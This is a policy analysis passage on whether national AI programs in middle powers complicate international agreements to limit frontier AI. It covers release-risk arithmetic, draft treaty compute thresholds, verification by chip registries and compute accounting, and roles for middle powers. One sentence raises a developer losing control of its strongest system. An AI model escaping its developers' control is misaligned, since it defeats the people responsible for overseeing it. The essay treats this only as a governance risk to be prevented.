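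*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a tougher version, in which only countries with internationally certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips. This would give the United States leverage over South Korea and Japan, whose planned clusters depend on Nvidia. It would also confirm their fear that a foreign government can stop their programs.

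Uppsala University (2026) suggests a partnership in which several countries develop models together. Members would have guaranteed access to those models and a say in how the partnership trains and controls them, which an access deal with an American company would not give them. The proposal concedes that the partnership would not favour safety by default, and that members have found computing power and energy hard to pool.

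Governments can also use open models instead of making an access deal. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) argues that restricting a supplier works poorly once other companies' models and Chinese open models can do much the same. A government will concede less for guaranteed access as the models it can download for free get better. Guaranteed access is therefore worth most when the leading American models are far ahead of the open ones, as Mythos seemed to be in April.

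Even a successful bargain would probably not end the national programs. The Stanford FSI memo predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access with domestic capacity in case the guarantee fails, and Ha and Krishnan both described their governments' plans the same way. The United States could more plausibly persuade South Korea or Japan to withhold the weights of a dangerous model than to stop building one, because a government can keep an unreleased model as insurance.

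## Whether more builders make AI agreements harder

An additional builder makes an agreement harder to keep only if it can release what the others have agreed to withhold. No national program could yet undermine a ban on releasing models as strong as the best American ones. But one Korean company, Motif, could probably have undermined a ban on releasing models as strong as the best from a year earlier, and more builders will be able to do the same as training gets cheaper.

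### What a limit has to achieve

In economics, a public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts.

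The economist Scott Barrett applies these rules to governments in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because a country that still has smallpox can reinfect all the others. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because the whole world could use what American researchers discovered.

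A ban on releasing dangerous models, like an effort to eradicate a disease, can fail because of one holdout, since one release anywhere makes the model available everywhere. But a builder can break the ban only if it can build a model the ban covers. In August 2026, South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best American model scored 63. South Korea's participation would not yet have mattered to a ban on models scoring above 50, but Motif 3's developer, a company with fewer than 30 employees, could have broken a ban on models scoring above 45.

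Other dangers come from the strongest system itself, whether or not anyone releases it. Its developer might lose control of it, or a government might use it to gain a decisive military advantage. While the leaders keep advancing, a country a year behind them adds little to these dangers. If the leaders stop, however, that country can catch up and take the lead, so small builders matter more under an agreement that halts frontier training than they do without one.

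Governments can sometimes solve a weakest-link problem, as they did with smallpox. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same tendency in experiments, where people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule.

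The last country outside an AI ban would have an incentive to stay out, because its companies could offer the strongest open model in the world without competition from those that had stopped. It would hold back only if it feared the danger more than it valued this advantage, and many governments still see catastrophic risks as remote.

The number of countries in a deal also affects how they can enforce it. Two countries can each threaten to resume what they gave up if the other cheats. With many members, Barrett argues, that threat loses credibility because carrying it out may hurt the enforcers more than the cheat. If one smaller country broke the deal by releasing a model, the United States and China would be very unlikely to restart a race they both feared, so they would need a more targeted penalty.

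The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave money to developing countries that joined. An AI agreement could similarly restrict chip sales to non-members and offer members access to frontier models.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more builders can raise the risk of harm even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts if it judges that the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include a member who misjudges it and acts.

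Suppose each of *n* builders has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and each decides independently. The chance that they all hold back is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Independent builders | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The 5% is only an illustration, but such a figure could come from the model that Bostrom and colleagues use. In that model, each member's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A member acts if its error is greater than 1, because its estimate is then positive, and this happens about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about half. A 5% chance for each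 member corresponds to a more clearly harmful action, with a true value of about −1.6.

The actors in this model are neither selfish nor reckless. A company that hoped to profit from a release, or a ministry with a yearly release target, would be more likely than they are to go ahead.

The curse can also prevent an agreement from starting. If a treaty needs ten governments to ratify it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. Negotiators can avoid this by letting the treaty take effect before every government ratifies it, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did without the United States. But this works badly for a weakest-link limit, which is only as effective as the restraint of the least restrained country.

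### What the arithmetic leaves out

National programs that rely on the same suppliers do not make fully independent decisions. Imagine ten programs, of which two train from scratch and eight adapt models from two foreign labs. If those labs stopped publishing, the eight would have nothing new to adapt. Only four builders, the two labs and the two programs that train from scratch, would be making independent decisions about new base models, and the chance of a dangerous release would be 19% rather than 40%. The 19% figure somewhat understates the risk, because one of the eight could fine-tune a harmless base model for a dangerous task.

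Builders also differ in what they can make. Suppose two leading developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, while eight weaker ones each have a 0.1% chance because they will probably never have such a model. The chance that at least one of the ten releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.95² × 0.999⁸, or 10.5%, and the eight weaker developers account for less than one percentage point of it.

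Counting countries can also be misleading. China alone has Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which all publish strong models, so even a deal between two governments has to restrain many companies. Each company also decides whether to publish each new model. Two companies with five models each make ten such decisions, as many as ten companies with one model each, although decisions by the same company are likely to be similar.

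National law can reduce the number of decision-makers by giving a single regulator the final say. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic country will be the one that allows the action. They suggest that members of a group share information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone or accept a majority vote. A vote would need a rule for who takes part, and if only countries able to build a dangerous model could vote, a country that had chosen not to develop one would lose its say.

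The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general approval have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is persuasive for most current national models, which help speakers of neglected languages and add little danger. It is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous and nobody could withdraw the file after its release.

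### The case that two countries are not enough

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for including everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the development of AI that far surpasses humans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps two years.

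The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It is aimed mainly at American and Chinese labs, but it would cover almost every serious national program. South Korea's A.X K1 and Solar Open 2 and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 70B all used more than 10²⁴ operations, so their developers could not train similar models again. India's Sarvam-105B and EKA-1 and Japan's LLM-jp-4 32B fall between the two limits, so similar runs would need approval and monitoring.

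The treaty's limits are so low because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about one to four years. A Korean team has already trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

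A halt might last longer than these figures suggest, because followers have less to learn from the leaders as they catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. That second source shrinks as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. The same should be true of a third country. Upstage and Soket built on published designs, and they would have to invent more for themselves as they approached the level at which the leaders had stopped.

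Growing supplies of computing power have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, they let a country that secretly breaks the pause reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the numbers Gan chose, but the mechanism also applies to South Korea and Japan. Noetra's cluster, due in June 2028, could open in the middle of a pause that began in 2027.

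### The case that it remains a two-player problem

The best counterargument is that middle powers build AI with inputs that others can withhold. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* argued in July 2025 that middle powers did not control the computing power, weights or APIs they needed, so their access depended on US and Chinese policy. South Korean, French and Swiss developers now have their own weights, though for weaker models, but middle powers still largely lack control over advanced chips.

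In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years, and some three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, to build a frontier model. That is 300 times as many chips as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier program, although South Korea's will be newer and faster. The United States could block the chips. It could also slow the project from the start by withholding the coding agents that now do much of the work in leading labs.

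If so, the United States and China could agree on limits and impose them through chip sales, model access and sanctions, without needing every other country's consent. Scher and colleagues expect something like this. In their treaty, the executive council starts with only those two members, and they think such a coalition could attract nearly all other states.

This argument works better for a limit at the frontier than for a lower one. A cluster that South Korea has already bought will keep working if the United States stops selling chips, and it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in weeks or months. Chip controls also need help from middle powers. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines, Japan supplies other equipment and South Korea makes the memory. These countries could obstruct an agreement even if they never train a strong model.

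Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few countries that refuse to comply. He sees a greater danger in such countries acquiring large numbers of chips that nobody can track.

### The releases that matter most today

Chinese labs' open models currently matter far more than any national program. The strongest model that anyone could download in August 2026 was Chinese, and without the Chinese releases it would have been Motif 3. By November, Moonshot's best open model was far ahead of France's Mistral Large 4.

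An agreement on open releases should therefore start with China and any American lab that might publish a comparable model. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing, their existing models would remain available, so a national program elsewhere would not raise the level of the strongest available model until it surpassed the last Chinese release. The further behind other countries were when the agreement began, the longer it could hold without them.

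Leicht objects to a middle-power project that would publish models close to the frontier. If the project stayed four months behind, American defenders would have only four months to prepare for each new danger before every terrorist group had the same tool, and American companies would have only four months to sell an exclusive product. Washington would therefore have security and commercial reasons to oppose the project.

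Chinese labs already put American defenders in much the same position, with a somewhat longer delay. A Korean or European program with the same policy would make little difference while the Chinese releases continued, but could replace them if they stopped.

### Inspecting a country with one large cluster

Under an agreement on training, each government would need ways to verify that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first locating the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips might report their own locations, but manufacturers would first have to make them harder to tamper with.

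A chip registry should be fairly easy to set up for a government-funded cluster. South Korea's planned 10,000 GPUs and Japan's planned 27,500 all come from Nvidia, and public agencies are paying for them, so there will be detailed purchase records. Registering the chips in private data centres would be much more work. Companies plan 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in South Korea by 2029, and inspectors would have to cover it even though it is outside the national program.

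Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to check what they are being used for, and Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a way to do this. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors check some of the records, for example by rerunning parts of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. They then add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs used. The operator passes if the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

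How thorough the accounts must be depends on the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, South Korea's cluster would take 22 to 96 days to reach it at 30% utilisation, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A forbidden run could therefore use only 6% to 26% of a year's chip-time.

| Cluster | Share of a year's chip-time needed for 10²⁶ operations | Share needed for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
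| South Korea, 10,000 GPUs | 6–26% | 0.06–0.26% |
| Japan, 27,500 GPUs | 2–10% | 0.02–0.10% |

A limit of 10²⁶ would leave inspectors some room for error, but the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would require them to account for almost every hour of a cluster's use, because South Korea's cluster could complete a training run of that size in a day or less.

Existing verification research mostly deals with larger operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. It describes six largely independent ways to check for violations: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could start the last three fairly soon. The technical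 methods still need considerable research to prevent a determined state from getting around them.

Interviews may work particularly well in a middle power, since few people there know how to train a large model. A secret project would have to recruit many of them, and people would notice their absence from other work. Commercial secrets would be harder to protect. Companies that supply factory data to Noetra, for instance, would worry about foreign inspectors rerunning its training jobs.

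Engineers could instead restrict what a cluster can do. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires far less. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can run a model but cannot efficiently join a large training run. This would suit a cluster that provides public chatbots, but South Korea and Japan want their new clusters for training, so they would lose much of what they paid for.

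Small clusters could also complicate agreements if developers learn to spread one training run over many sites, because several clusters of about 5,000 chips could then together do the work of a large one. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is essential. National computing programs have the opposite effect because they spread chips across more countries.

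None of these methods can recover weights that a developer has already released. A registry tracks chips, but weights are a file that anyone can copy, and Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that needed 10,000 or more GPUs to train may need only a few to run. A.X K1, for example, fits on four of the chips that SK Telecom used to train it. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 chips of a similar class outside monitored sites, which is enough to keep using A.X K1 without an inspector seeing it.

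Scher and colleagues accept this for today's models, which they don't consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone released a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters. Verification therefore has to prevent such a model's release, and preferably its training.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that they accepted intrusive inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war posed an unacceptable risk. The paper assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would see AI in much the same way. That may be true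 of a government after a disaster, but the governments now paying for national models do not describe those models as an unacceptable risk.

The comparison with nuclear arms control works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are hard to make and come from a few facilities, so inspectors can count them. The comparison fails for model weights, because once they are published anyone can copy them. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, but this did not give every other country a bomb. If an Indian company published the weights of a dangerous model, everyone could have them the same day. The treaty has survived a few holdouts, but a ban on releasing weights might not survive a single holdout that was capable enough.

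Publishing a nuclear secret also gives people less than publishing model weights, because anyone who downloads the weights has the finished product. Bostrom and colleagues recall that staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it, when probably only four governments knew it. Readers would still have needed rare materials and a large industry to build a bomb.

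### Verifiers, brokers and blocs

Middle powers might also help an agreement to work. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both the United States and China. Neither great power can easily check the other's claims about its AI systems, and Tran argues that this gives countries in between an opportunity to certify and audit systems and translate between different sets of rules. These countries can also delay commitments or align with one side on selected issues, which would protect their own freedom but might do little for an agreement.

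Singapore has come closest to this role. It brought together scientists from many countries for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which lists some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where rivals could all benefit from cooperating. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more selective, finding that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. A middle power that wants to help soon could therefore start by developing and testing verification methods.

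Hosting a conference is much easier than certifying an American or Chinese lab. A certifier would need access to secrets that both governments protect, and each government would suspect the certifier of favoring the other. South Korea relies on American chips and has its own companies to promote, so China might not regard it as neutral. Singapore has no frontier developer to protect, but its national program depends on Alibaba.

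Hosting trusted machines would be a more limited task. Several of the methods Baker and colleagues describe need a small cluster that both sides can physically secure, where inspectors can rerun parts of a computing job without being able to steal the model. A third country could provide the building, electricity and some of the staff, and the two powers could check the equipment themselves so that they would not have to rely on the host for accurate results.

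Schwab and colleagues similarly think that middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier labs but can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. They also argue that countries can fill gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which AI abilities to prohibit. South Korea could require dangerous-capability tests for its own strongest models and use the same methods later in an international system.

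Middle powers could also act together. Brookings proposes a joint effort to keep enough capacity and bargaining power that dependence does not become "subordination". It would concentrate on industrial AI and robotics, where American suppliers are less dominant, though China is already strong. Scale is a serious obstacle. The Stanford AI Index, which Brookings cites, puts American private AI investment at nearly $286 billion in 2025. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) proposes a smaller partnership, in which Britain and Canada would help each other adopt AI in their economies and armed forces.

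A bloc could make an agreement easier by reducing the number of separate decisions. If ten builders accepted one set of release rules and settled disputes by majority vote, the United States and China would negotiate with one partner instead of ten. In the earlier example, going from twelve independent decision-makers to three would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 46% to 14%. But the bloc could also pool its money and chips to build a third frontier developer. Leicht's $500 billion project would do that, although he does not expect it to happen. A bloc would help an agreement most if it shared release rules and inspectors before it shared a training cluster.

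The 2026 proposals mostly don't specify these roles in detail. Scher and colleagues would let other states with particular leverage over AI development join their council later, a criterion that should favour South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A seat would give these countries a reason to help enforce the rules on chips. More members would also slow decisions, which is why the proposal starts with only two.

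### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to shape frontier development altogether. Leicht points to the delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act and argues that no American government will let others dictate its AI policy. Foreign rules worked best when few politicians paid attention to them, and AI now gets a lot of attention. Pressure from abroad also lets American critics dismiss safety rules as a European import.

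He is especially critical of a plan by Conjecture, an AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI for middle powers to force the United States to slow down, if necessary by threatening critical digital infrastructure. He credits the two groups with being honest about what such pressure would take. But he considers the plan close to impossible, because each member would have a strong incentive to leave the coalition and make its own deal with Washington.

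Leicht wants these governments to prepare for powerful AI that they cannot stop. Leicht recommends that they defend against AI-assisted crime and attacks, protect workers and public finances if income moves to American companies, and use their rearmament programs to pay for defensive technology. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

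Much of this advice holds whether or not an agreement is possible. No government can recall released weights, so hospitals, banks and power companies will need better defences against people who misuse the models. A country can pay for those defences without waiting for the United States or China.

Leicht's argument is less convincing for countries that train strong models themselves, because it concerns their influence over American and Chinese labs. South Korea can set conditions for Motif, SK Telecom or the companies in its frontier program without any influence abroad. It can require tests before release, and as a large shareholder it may be able to keep a dangerous model's weights private. A government that regulated only deployment would give up these powers just as its own developers approached the level where the powers mattered.
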